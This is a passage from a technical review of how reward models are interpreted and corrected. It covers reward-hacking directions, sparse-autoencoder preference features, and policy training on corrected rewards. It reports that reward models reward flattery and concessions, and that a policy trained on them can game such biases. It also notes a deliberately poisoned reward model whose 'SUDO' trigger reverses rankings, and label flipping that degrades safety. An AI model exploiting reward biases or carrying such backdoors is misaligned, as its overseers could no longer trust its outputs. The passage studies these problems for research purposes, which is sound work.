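so every difference that goes into the average has a positive dot product with w, and the average must have one too. Suppose that w = (1, 0) and the differences for two pairs are (1, 2) and (−1, 2). Their average is (0, 2), which has a cosine of 0 with w. Only the first pair fools the model, and its difference has a cosine of 0.45. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of reasoning circular analysis, or "double dipping": using the same data to select cases and then to draw conclusions about them.

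Selection could also explain the size of the increase. If the differences were pure noise, equally strong in 100 directions, the average of nine that happened to have a positive dot product with w would typically have a cosine of about 0.23 with w. With noise equally strong in 4,096 directions, the cosine would be only 0.04, but real activations tend to vary much more along some directions than others.

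Filtering still has a practical purpose because it guarantees that the head rewards the direction being removed. When all the pairs are used, the cosine is negative for 17 of the 31 directions, so the model already penalises the flaw on average. Removing such a direction would remove that penalty and help the hacked answers. To show that filtering improves the correction, the researchers would need to edit the head with directions from the filtered pairs and from all the pairs, then compare the accuracies.

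### One direction or several

The paper also concludes that reward hacking occupies a multidimensional subspace of the activations. But the dimension of HARVE's subspace follows from its procedure, which takes one direction per targeted flaw and discards a dimension only if the directions are almost exactly linearly dependent. Three or four noisy averages in a space of thousands of dimensions will almost never be that close to dependent, even if they all estimate the same underlying direction.

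The edit can't reveal the number of dimensions either, because it always amounts to changing the head along a single direction. Let p be Pw rescaled to length 1. Then (w·p)p = Pw, and so

w − αPw = w − α(w·p)p.

Nulling p alone therefore gives every answer the same score as nulling the whole subspace. Using several flaws can lead to a better choice of p, but the improved scores don't show that the model represents hacking in several dimensions.

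### The "super-additive" gain

Another experiment splits each hacking direction into a part along a *style direction*, s, and a remainder at right angles to it. Removing s lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 0.81 points, while removing the remainder raised it by 5.32 and removing the full directions raised it by 16.67. Liu and colleagues call this super-additive and conclude that hacking arises from "jointly interacting" directions.

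However, removing the full direction isn't the same as removing both of its parts. Write v = as + bu, where u is the remainder rescaled to length 1 and a² + b² = 1. Removing v subtracts

(w·v)v = a²(w·s)s + b²(w·u)u + ab[(w·s)u + (w·u)s].

The terms in square brackets are cross terms that appear only when both s and u are removed. They can change the score even when the features don't interact.

Suppose the activation has two coordinates, style and a specific flaw, and the head is w = (2, 0), so the reward increases with style and doesn't depend on the flaw. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a hacked answer matches the gold answer in style but has 5 more units of the flaw.

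| Direction removed | New head | Change in the hacked answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Style, (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Flaw, (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Full direction, (0.6, 0.8) | (1.28, −0.96) | −4.8 |

Neither separate removal affects this pair, but removing the full direction lowers the hacked answer's lead by 4.8 points. As with the earlier direction that mixed length and quality, the edit created a new penalty, though the penalty is useful on this benchmark.

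Accuracy gains can also be super-additive when the removals' effects on the score gap simply add, because a pair counts as corrected only when the other answer scores higher. If the hacked answer leads by 5 points and each of two removals cuts that lead by 3, neither removal corrects the pair alone, but applying both cuts the lead by 6, which corrects it.

A direct test would be to remove s and the remainder together. Because these two directions are at right angles, the changes in each answer's score would add up exactly. If accuracy still rose by much less than 16.67 points, the extra gain would come from the cross terms.

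### What the style direction measures

The researchers built the style direction from gold answers for flaws they weren't targeting. They took the average final activation of the longest quarter of these answers and subtracted that of the shortest quarter. The style direction's cosine with the hacking directions averaged 0.40. Within pairs, differences along the style direction correlated with differences in token count at only 0.20 on average. They conclude that the direction represents elaboration, polish and confidence rather than literal length.

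The low correlation is weak evidence for this, because the benchmark was designed to keep length nearly constant within pairs. Where length varies, the results are mixed. Answers with invented sources were longer than the gold answers by 44 tokens in the pairs used for one model and 36 in those used for another, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.60. Answers with unsupportive citations were also longer, but their correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.55 across seven models. Each figure comes from only about 20 pairs.

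The pairs with removed hedges give better evidence because the two answers differ in length by about one token on average. The directions for this flaw still have cosines of 0.23 to 0.62 with the style direction, so the style direction seems to include something besides length, possibly confidence.

The direction may also reflect the subject of the question. Fein and colleagues built their GSM8K length direction from long and short solutions to the same problems, but here the long and short answers respond to different questions. A complicated eviction case needs a longer answer than a simple definition, so the direction could partly represent the complexity of the question.

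Removing the style direction also had very different effects across models. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by 8.6 points for GRM-Llama-3.2. For the smaller InternLM2, it fell by 15.4 points on the targeted flaws and by 11.2 on the other flaws in this comparison. The average change of −0.81 points is therefore not representative of either model. InternLM2's style direction apparently includes information that helps to identify good answers.

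### Use in selection and training

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use their edited reward models to select answers or train a policy. Reversing a direction is particularly risky during selection or training, because a policy can earn reward by moving the opposite way. If removing hedges now lowers the score, adding unnecessary ones may raise it, and an edit that penalises unsupported citations may encourage a policy to leave out useful ones. RewardHackBench can't detect either problem because none of its pairs includes an overcorrected answer. The BiasReducer experiments do include best-of-N selection and policy training with an edited RM-Mistral, but the edit is different from HARVE's.

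## Finding preference features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from unlabelled text, so researchers don't have to name a bias before finding its direction, as Fein and colleagues did, or collect pairs that a reward model got wrong, as HARVE requires. They then find out which directions change the reward model's score, and read the texts that activate those directions to work out what they represent.

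### How the dictionary is learned

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The sparse kind encodes an activation h as a long list of numbers z, then decodes the list into an approximation of h:

z = TopK( E(h − b) ), ĥ = Dz + b.

Training sets the matrices E and D and the vector b so as to minimise the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². TopK keeps the K largest numbers in the list and sets the rest to zero. If fᵢ is the i-th column of D, then

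h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_M f_M,

where at most K of the terms are not zero. The columns of D are the dictionary. Each column is a direction in activation space, usually called a feature, and it is active on a token when its zᵢ is above zero. For a small reward model whose activations have 2,048 entries, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Other designs replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the zᵢ, which also pushes most of them to zero.

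With eight times as many directions as dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write an activation as a sum of them. The limit on active features favours directions that match recurring patterns, such as a web address or an apology. The training objective doesn't involve the score, so the dictionary contains whatever helps to rebuild activations. A pattern that affects the score but barely changes the activation may not get a feature.

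Ablating a feature means setting its zᵢ to zero, which changes h to h − zᵢfᵢ and has no effect on texts in which the feature is inactive. Nulling the direction fᵢ removes the whole component of h along fᵢ, including what other features contribute to it. Suppose that f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and that a text activates only the second feature, with z₂ = 5, so that h = (3, 4). Ablating the first feature does nothing, because z₁ is already zero. Nulling f₁ leaves (0, 4), which removes part of the second feature. With a reward head of (1, 1), nulling would lower the score from 7 to 4.

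### Estimating a feature's effect on the score

Ablating 32,000 features one at a time takes 32,000 runs of the model for every batch of text. *Attribution patching*, a linear approximation to activation patching, is much cheaper. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to h, then

change in score from ablating feature i ≈ −zᵢ(g·fᵢ).

One backward pass gives the gradient g at every token, and so an estimate for every feature. Leaving normalisation aside, g at the final activation is the reward head w, and the estimate there is exact.

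At earlier layers, the gradient estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with z until z = 1 and then stays level. At z = 3 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but ablating the feature lowers the score by 1. *Integrated gradients* reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the ablated and the original activation. With four evenly spaced points (0.375, 1.125, 1.875 and 2.625), the gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others. The estimate becomes −3 × 0.25 = −0.75, much closer to the true change of −1. Researchers then ablate the features with the largest estimates and measure the real change.

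### Features of a GPT-J preference model

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) made an early attempt to find preference features in a reward model, also called a preference model. The model was built on GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about which of two answers is more helpful or harmless. Brinkmann trained one autoencoder, with about 32,000 features, on each of layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20.

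Riggs scored about 155,000 preference pairs and kept the 2,000 with the largest difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers. Riggs then used attribution patching, with four steps of integrated gradients, to pick the 300 most important of the 32,000 features. Ablating only those, one at a time, took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate every feature. Finally, Riggs wrote new answers to test whether the features represented what they seemed to.

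| Text that activates the features | Effect on score | Result of ablation on test answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lowers it | Scores rise, but part of the gap remains |
| Repeated text | Lowers it | Two features close most of the gap in one example, but less on average |
| URLs | Lowers it | Ablating the top five features leaves a gap |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Raises it | Four features close the gap in only two variants |
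| "You're right. I'm wrong." | Raises it | Three features close part of the gap |

Some of these effects are undesirable. Made-up web addresses scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris, and "I don't know" scored lower than a "yo mama" joke. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. Conceding that the user was right also raised the score on questions about books, whales and planets, as well as capitals.

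The features are often narrower than the concept a person would name. An exchange of thanks has four features, one for "Thank you", one for a "No problem" that follows it, one for the word "problem" in that phrase and one for the punctuation afterwards. Web addresses have separate features for "https", slashes, dots and "com".

This splitting may partly explain why ablation rarely closed the whole gap. For repeated text, Riggs found a second feature that was active on the punctuation after the repetition and had a cosine similarity of only 0.14 with the first. Ablating both features narrowed the gap, but some of it remained on average across five questions and four paraphrases, even when Riggs ablated several more features.

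The test answers also differed in ways other than the target property. For example, some of the "I don't know" comparisons varied in punctuation, which the model rewards separately. Any remaining gap could therefore come from missing features or from these other differences.

Riggs reports other limits too. Features for films and famous people had large estimated effects, but Riggs couldn't use them to write higher-scoring answers. The autoencoders for later layers reconstructed activations poorly. And the 2,000 extreme pairs are about 1 percent of the data, so the analysis could easily have missed features that matter mostly in ordinary pairs.

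### Reading the examples instead

One commenter on the post asked whether the autoencoder was needed, since developers already look at high-scoring answers, notice that many contain a phrase such as "thank you", and test this by adding it to other answers. Riggs replied that features suggest hypotheses and also show when an edit has accidentally changed something else that affects the score, such as the final full stop. That seems an advantage, but Riggs didn't compare the two approaches. A careful reader might well have found "thank you" and "https" without the autoencoder, since both are visible in the text.

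Another commenter searched the training data for the phrases. In HH-RLHF, "https://" appears only in the preferred answer in 199 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 940. For "I don't know", the counts are 165 and 230. Choosing the answer without the phrase would therefore pick the preferred answer in 83 percent of these pairs for "https://", but in only 58 percent for "I don't know".

The labels easily explain the first penalty. The second may be another case of a reward model amplifying a weak tendency, like the length bias that Singhal and colleagues found in WebGPT. The 199 pairs in which the answer with the link won would make a good test. If the model ranks those pairs correctly, its penalty for links depends on context, and the short test answers make the penalty seem more uniform than it is.

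### Features already present in preference data

A text search can only find phrases that someone thinks to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to search seven preference datasets more systematically, without looking inside a reward model. They turned each answer into a vector with a general-purpose embedding model, subtracted one answer's vector from the other's in each pair, and trained an autoencoder on the differences. Each dataset's autoencoder had only 32 features, with about four active per pair. A language model described each feature based on five pairs where the feature's value was high. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding word count fixed.

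The table shows some of the effects, as changes in win rate in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice without a clarifying question | +7 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
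| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

In five of the datasets, 47 features (of at most 160) were statistically significant predictors of people's choices. Used together, a dataset's features predicted choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. The features' improvement over chance (0.5) was about two-thirds of the reward model's.

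The result for uncertainty is directly relevant to Riggs's experiment because the GPT-J model was trained on HH-RLHF. The penalty on "I don't know" reflects a preference that is visible in the data without access to the model. To tell whether the model has exaggerated that preference, one would also need to estimate the feature's effect on the reward model's choices in the same way and compare it with the effect on people's choices.

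A feature's description can also mislead. Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the 34-point penalty on sustainability and concluded that the topic was usually irrelevant to the question, so the penalty doesn't seem to mean that annotators were hostile to it. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

Because the LMArena data favors responses that don't refuse, a reward model trained on it got 8.9 percent of RewardBench 2's safety questions right, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy on them rose to 46.2 percent, with no clear loss on other questions.

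Luke Marks and colleagues studied the finished policy in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024). They trained autoencoders on the activations of language models fine-tuned on feedback, then trained probes on the resulting features to estimate what feedback a text would have received. They compared these estimates with the real feedback. This tests what the policy learned from its training, which may differ from what the reward model rewards. (Samuel Marks, of *The Geometry of Truth*, is a different researcher.)

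### Choosing training pairs by their safety features

Shi and colleagues also edited preference data, but they chose the pairs using features from a reward model's own activations. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs concerned with safety, and trained an autoencoder on each model's activations three-quarters of the way through its layers. For each feature they computed

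s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C),

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the feature's total activation on preferred and rejected answers, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest s, positive or negative, for relevance to safety. The 32 that got the top rating became the safety features, and each pair's safety score measures how much more its preferred answer activates the safe features, and how much less the unsafe ones, than its rejected answer does.

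The researchers tested the scores by reversing the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and training new reward models on the changed data. The table gives the smaller model's RewardBench accuracy, in percent, with 5 percent of the labels reversed.

| How the reversed pairs were chosen | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
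| GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the pairs | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| Safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing labels based on the safety features lowered safety accuracy the most and did not lower chat accuracy. Reversing 0.5 percent of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1 percent.

Cleaning the data had a smaller effect. When Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 4 percent of pairs, safety accuracy rose to 94.2 percent in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 percent in the larger one. Removing pairs at random gave accuracies between 91.2 and 93.0 percent in the smaller model, depending on how many they removed, so a gain of 2 points is not much larger than the noise.

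Some of the removed pairs may also have been useful. In one low-scoring pair, the user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The preferred answer gives writing advice, and the rejected one refuses on the grounds that poisoning is harmful. A reward model needs pairs like this to learn not to reward needless refusals.

Feature 11702 is listed among the unsafe features as "harmful or unsafe content", but both GPT-4o and a human annotator describe it as active on text about *avoiding* harm. In one of its example pairs, the rejected answer refuses to explain a move in a video game. The feature may therefore represent excessive caution.

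These experiments show that the features identify training pairs that matter for safety, but not that the original reward model's score depends on the features. Movva and colleagues got a similarly large effect from text embeddings alone. Direct evidence that the score depends on the features is much more limited. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of one feature, associated with refusing harmful requests, by 5. The preferred answers' scores rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 chat pairs. The increase in the safety pairs is some evidence that the model uses the feature. The tiny change in the chat pairs mostly confirms that the feature is inactive in ordinary chat, because multiplying an activation of zero has no effect.

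### Suppressing formatting features

SteerRM tests more directly whether a reward model uses particular features, by ablating them and measuring the model's accuracy. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, then copy each one without the formatting but with the same wording. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version, kept the top ten, and set them to zero in six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B.

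The search used an existing public set of sparse autoencoders for the underlying language model, with 131,072 features per layer. These reconstructed the reward models' activations well up to layer 9 and much worse afterwards, probably because reward training changes the later layers more, so the search covered only the first ten layers. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, and several of them respond to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

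The change raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 46.2 to 53.5 percent, but lowered it from 88.1 to 83.0 percent on Easy pairs and by 1.0 point on Normal pairs, where the two answers match in style. A model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on all three. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so the ten features account for roughly 30 percent of it. Some of the rest may come from length.

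Reward models depend on these features to different degrees. Sun and colleagues took the ten features chosen for a Skywork model and zeroed them in the other five models. The accuracy of Tulu, from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 33.9 to 62.3 percent on Hard but fell from 91.9 to 54.2 percent on Easy, so it now did better when the *incorrect* answer had the more elaborate style. Its overall accuracy fell from 66.5 to 60.0 percent. A correction that suits one model can therefore overcorrect another, even though all six share the dictionary.

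The method also applies to politeness. Adding polite phrases such as "glad to help" to incorrect answers lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 percent, and zeroing politeness features raised it to 66.0 percent. Out of 200 test pairs, the model got nine fewer right and then ten more.

### Features behind unstable preferences

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses autoencoders to study rankings that change when the text changes but its meaning supposedly doesn't. It makes three kinds of change to pairs that a reward model ranks correctly:

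- GPT-4o paraphrases the words to which the score is most sensitive, repeatedly, until the ranking reverses.
- A warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" goes at the end of the better answer, and an endorsement at the end of the worse one.
- The trigger word "SUDO" goes into the prompt of a reward model that other researchers had deliberately poisoned to respond to it.

Paraphrasing reversed 41 percent of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's correct rankings on HH-RLHF, and the added sentences reversed 36 percent. The trigger reversed 92.5 percent in the poisoned model. The added sentences are the least convincing test of stability, because an answer that warns readers not to trust it is a worse answer, and a person might rank it lower too.

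A classifier then labeled pairs as altered or unaltered using either autoencoder features or raw activations from layer 12, averaged over each answer. For paraphrases of HH-RLHF answers, its accuracy was 94.6 percent with the features and 50.9 percent with the raw activations. The features are computed from those same activations, so their advantage may come partly from when the averaging happens. The autoencoder sets weak features to zero at each token before averaging, so a feature that is active on a single word still shows up in the average, while averaging the raw activations would blur it.

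Part of the 94.6 percent accuracy also comes from recognising GPT-4o's style. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, accuracy dropped to 72.5 percent. The classifier still ranked altered pairs above unaltered ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.896, so a badly placed threshold probably explains much of the drop.

The paper tries two corrections. The first suppresses the 200 features whose activation rises most in altered text. For the Llama model, this restored the right ranking in 29.5 percent of paraphrased pairs but reversed the ranking in 14.2 percent of the unaltered pairs, all of which the model had ranked correctly. It also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, as the next table shows for features chosen from four sets of altered pairs.

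| Source of the suppressed features | Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | Skywork-V2-Qwen-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Paraphrases of HH-RLHF | 81.4 | 59.6 |
| Added sentences, HH-RLHF | 81.3 | 57.9 |
| Paraphrases of TruthfulQA | 80.8 | 59.8 |
| Added sentences, TruthfulQA | 80.4 | 58.3 |

The loss hardly depends on which features the correction suppresses. A likely cause is that the method replaces the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which omits whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Overlap between the four sets is a possible but less likely explanation. These autoencoders were trained only on HH-RLHF conversations, while RewardBench 2 includes maths and precise instructions. Subtracting only the suppressed features from the original activation would avoid this loss.

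The second correction adds a term to the score instead of changing the activation. The term is a weighted sum of all the features, with weights learned from altered and unaltered pairs. For the Llama model, it restored 81.3 percent of the rankings that the added sentences had reversed, but only 20.5 percent of those that paraphrasing had reversed. RewardBench 2 accuracy stayed at 86.4 percent. This more successful correction is a supervised direction expressed in autoencoder features, and is in effect a second reward head trained on labelled examples, like the sycophancy penalty that Papadatos and Freedman subtracted.

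### A reward model made of features

In the reward models that Riggs, Shi, Sun and their colleagues studied, several layers lie between the features and the score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed those layers. Their design, SARM, cuts a language model off at its middle layer, attaches a pretrained autoencoder's encoder there, and computes the score directly from the features:

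r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M.

The version built on an 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active on the last token. Each active feature contributes exactly zᵢwᵢ to the score, so calculating its contribution requires no gradient or approximation. Changing a feature's weight affects only the scores of answers in which that feature is active. When the researchers increased the weight of one safety feature, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose and other scores barely changed.

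The largest SARM model scored 73.6 percent on RewardBench 2, while an older Skywork model about twice its size scored 71.8 percent. Newer reward models score much higher, including the one above at 87.0 percent, but the comparison suggests that computing the score from a sparse layer needn't make a reward model less accurate. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly fits a simple reward head to a language model's autoencoder features, training less than 1 percent as many parameters as a conventional reward model requires.

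Good accuracy doesn't show that the features have kept their original meanings. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder but kept training the layers below it, so the activations that reach it have changed since it learned its dictionary. With a random encoder, their model still reached 68.4 percent accuracy, about 5 points less than with the pretrained one, so the lower layers can evidently adapt to almost any set of directions.

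GPT-4o described the features after this training, but its descriptions only loosely match the texts that activate each feature. A feature labelled "ethical considerations" is active on texts that include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", and a feature described as capturing derogatory and offensive text is active on advice to live frugally and use aliases.

### Autoencoder features and supervised directions

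The clearest advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they can reveal preferences nobody suspected. A researcher is unlikely to have built matched pairs to test whether a reward model gives a higher score to "No problem" after "Thank you".

That advantage is smaller in the later studies. Shi and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* all choose features by contrasting two groups of texts, much as one computes a difference of means. This selection is supervised even though the dictionary isn't, so the chosen features can still mix length with quality if the two groups aren't matched for length.

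Sparse autoencoders also suit some concepts poorly. Their features should be inactive on most texts, but every answer has a length, so length is hard to represent as such a feature. Sycophancy depends on how an answer relates to the prompt, and nothing in an autoencoder's training particularly favours a separate feature for that relation. When a concept is split across a dozen features, it is easy to miss some of them and remove the concept only in part, whereas a difference of means combines the pieces into one direction. The AxBench results for chat models also favour the difference of means over autoencoder features for concepts known in advance.

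Two of these papers compare the approaches in reward models and find that autoencoders work much better. When Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 66–71 percent to 47–60 percent. They conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* subtracted five times the average difference between altered and unaltered text, and in one case the Qwen model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell to 16.9 percent.

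Both baselines differ from nulling because they subtract a fixed vector d, which changes every activation by the same amount, whether or not the text contains the concept. At the final activation, this would not affect which answer scores higher, because w·(h − d) = w·h − w·d shifts both scores equally. At earlier layers, it pushes activations for plain text as far from their usual range as those for Markdown text, with unpredictable effects on the rest of the network. Nulling removes only as much of the direction as each activation contains, and Fein and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy only slightly at the final layer.

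The difference of means and sparse autoencoder features have yet to be compared on the same matched pairs at the same layer. An experiment could null the difference of means in one copy of a reward model, subtract the selected features from the original activations in another, and measure how much of the bias and accuracy each copy keeps.

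## What happens when a policy is trained on a corrected reward model

In most tests so far, researchers edited a reward model, rescored a fixed set of answers and checked whether a bias had shrunk. The effect of training a policy on the edited model's scores is harder to predict, because the policy changes what it writes. If a correction removes the reward for length, the policy may raise its score through some other feature that the reward model overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*.

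### Linear reliance

Their analysis starts with a measure of how much a score depends on features of the text, such as word count or expressed confidence. Let Φ be the vector of an answer's features and r its score. The *linear reliance* of the score on the features is

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr],

where E is the average over a chosen set of answers, the audit set. The entries of g are the weights of a least-squares fit of the score on the features, with no constant term. The dot product w·v depends only on the reward head and a direction, but g also depends on which answers are in the audit set.

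To remove the reliance on feature i, one subtracts that feature's part of the fit:

r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ.

The corrected score always passes an audit on the same answers, even if the correction made the reward model worse. Least-squares weights depend linearly on the score, and a fit to φᵢ itself gives weight 1 to φᵢ and 0 to the other features. Subtracting gᵢφᵢ therefore lowers the i-th weight from gᵢ to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged.

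The reward model's reliance on a feature can be different on answers outside the audit set. Suppose the only feature, φ, is length, measured in hundreds of words above or below 300. A reward model adds 1 point per hundred words up to 400 words and nothing after that. The audit set has one answer of 200 words and one of 400, so φ is −1 and 1, and the scores are also −1 and 1. The formula gives g = (1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1, and the corrected scores are both 0.

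Now suppose the policy writes answers of 400 and 600 words, so φ is 1 and 3. The original model scores both at 1. The corrected scores are 0 and −2, and the reliance on length is (1×0 + 3×(−2))/(1 + 9) = −0.6. The correction penalizes longer answers in a range where length did not affect the original score.

This guarantee doesn't apply exactly to nulling, which removes a direction in the activations rather than a measured feature of the text. But nulling a difference of means always closes the average gap in the examples used to compute it, which is a similar guarantee.

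### An example with length and confidence

Training can also change a policy's answers in unwanted ways when the reliance is the same everywhere. Policy training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the starting policy π₀. The ideal result of such training is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

so each answer becomes more likely the higher its score, starting from how likely it was before.

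Suppose the features are length and confidence, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the starting policy's answers. Their correlation is −0.5, because hedges and caveats make an answer longer and less confident. The score is length plus confidence, and β is 1. If the features are normally distributed, training shifts their means by Σc/β, where Σ is the covariance matrix and c is the vector of the score's weights.

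| Policy | Weights on length and confidence | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on the original score | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trained on the corrected score | 0, 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

With the original score, the average confidence is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the reward for length favours longer answers, which hedge more. The correction removes the reward for length, so average confidence rises to 1. An audit would correctly report that reliance on length fell from 1 to 0 and reliance on confidence stayed at 1.

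Whether the correction raises or lowers average confidence depends on the sign of the correlation. If the correlation were +0.5, the correction would *lower* average confidence from 1.5 to 1, and if it were 0, average confidence wouldn't change.

The change in confidence is −ρa/β, where ρ is the correlation and a is the original weight on length. This doesn't depend on the weight on confidence, so confidence would rise by the same 0.5 even if the reward model gave it no weight. In that case, training on the original score would lower confidence to −0.5, and the correction would only bring it back to 0. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in the average of another spurious feature as redirection, so their definition includes side effects like this one, in which the policy isn't exploiting a second bias.

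### Training with a length penalty

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback for 600 steps. Their algorithm was GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' experiments, provided the scores. The full reward was

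reward = score − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four random seeds for each value. This penalty acts on the token count. It doesn't involve a probe or a concept direction, and it leaves the reward model's activations and head as they were.

The table gives the average results without the penalty and with the strongest one. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions with free-form answers.

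| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Neither accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions nor sycophancy changed by a statistically significant amount. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

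It is less clear that the policy swapped one reward-model bias for another. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new overconfidence comes from the policy being wrong more often. Hedges also add tokens, so a length penalty would discourage them even if the reward model had no preference for confident wording, although Fein and colleagues found that this one does penalise hedging. Training a policy on the length penalty without the reward model would help to separate the two explanations.

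The penalty was also strong, and the researchers chose its size instead of estimating it from the model's reliance on length. At λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points. Skywork-Llama-8B had only a weak preference for longer answers on open-ended prompts, and it penalised long maths solutions, so the penalty may well have rewarded brevity instead of making the reward neutral about length. If so, the experiment shows the harm from pushing a policy to be brief, and is weaker evidence about the effects of removing a bias.

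### Two published length corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections, Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' nulling method, on five reward models. Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both this paper and the nulling paper. These tests were the best-of-N comparisons described earlier, which involved no policy training.

Nulling did better than calibration, improving the selected answers to open-ended prompts for four of the five reward models. Calibration had mixed results on those prompts and lowered maths accuracy by 3.6 points for one model.

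Neither the training experiment nor the nulling experiment gives much evidence about how a policy would behave if trained on a reward model with the direction nulled. A token penalty applies the same rate to every answer. Nulling changes a score only to the extent that the answer's activation lies along the direction, so a policy might respond quite differently to it.

However, nulling's effect on the scale of the scores would matter in training. Halving every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling β, so the policy stays closer to where it started. Nulling hedging narrowed the average lead of good answers over bad ones in two of the Skywork models. If all differences shrank in the same proportion, the effect would be equivalent to raising β by 40 percent in Skywork-Qwen-8B and nearly quadrupling it in the other model. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure this change, because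 rankings are the same at any scale. Training algorithms that rescale the rewards in each batch cancel part of the effect.

### What an audit on fixed answers can't settle

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a failed one, even if the benchmark includes each answer's true quality.

The proof varies only the starting policy, and the table adapts its example. The score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, but only quality matters. β is 1, and the correction removes the reliance on length. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit set, but length is correlated with the other two in the starting policies' answers, as the table shows.

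| Starting policy | Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each change is the difference between a policy trained on the corrected score and one trained on the original. All four rows use the same reward model, correction and audit set, so any benchmark computed from these alone gives the same result for each row.

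This assumes that the audit answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy, as they do in most reward model benchmarks. If they come from the starting policy and β is known, weighting each answer by exp(r/β) gives an estimate of what the trained policy would write. The estimate is poor when training leads the policy to answers it rarely gave before.

The theorem also shows only that audits can fail, and they may still be informative on average. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N sampling results and 0.61 with PPO training results. The link was weaker in the MRMBench experiment.

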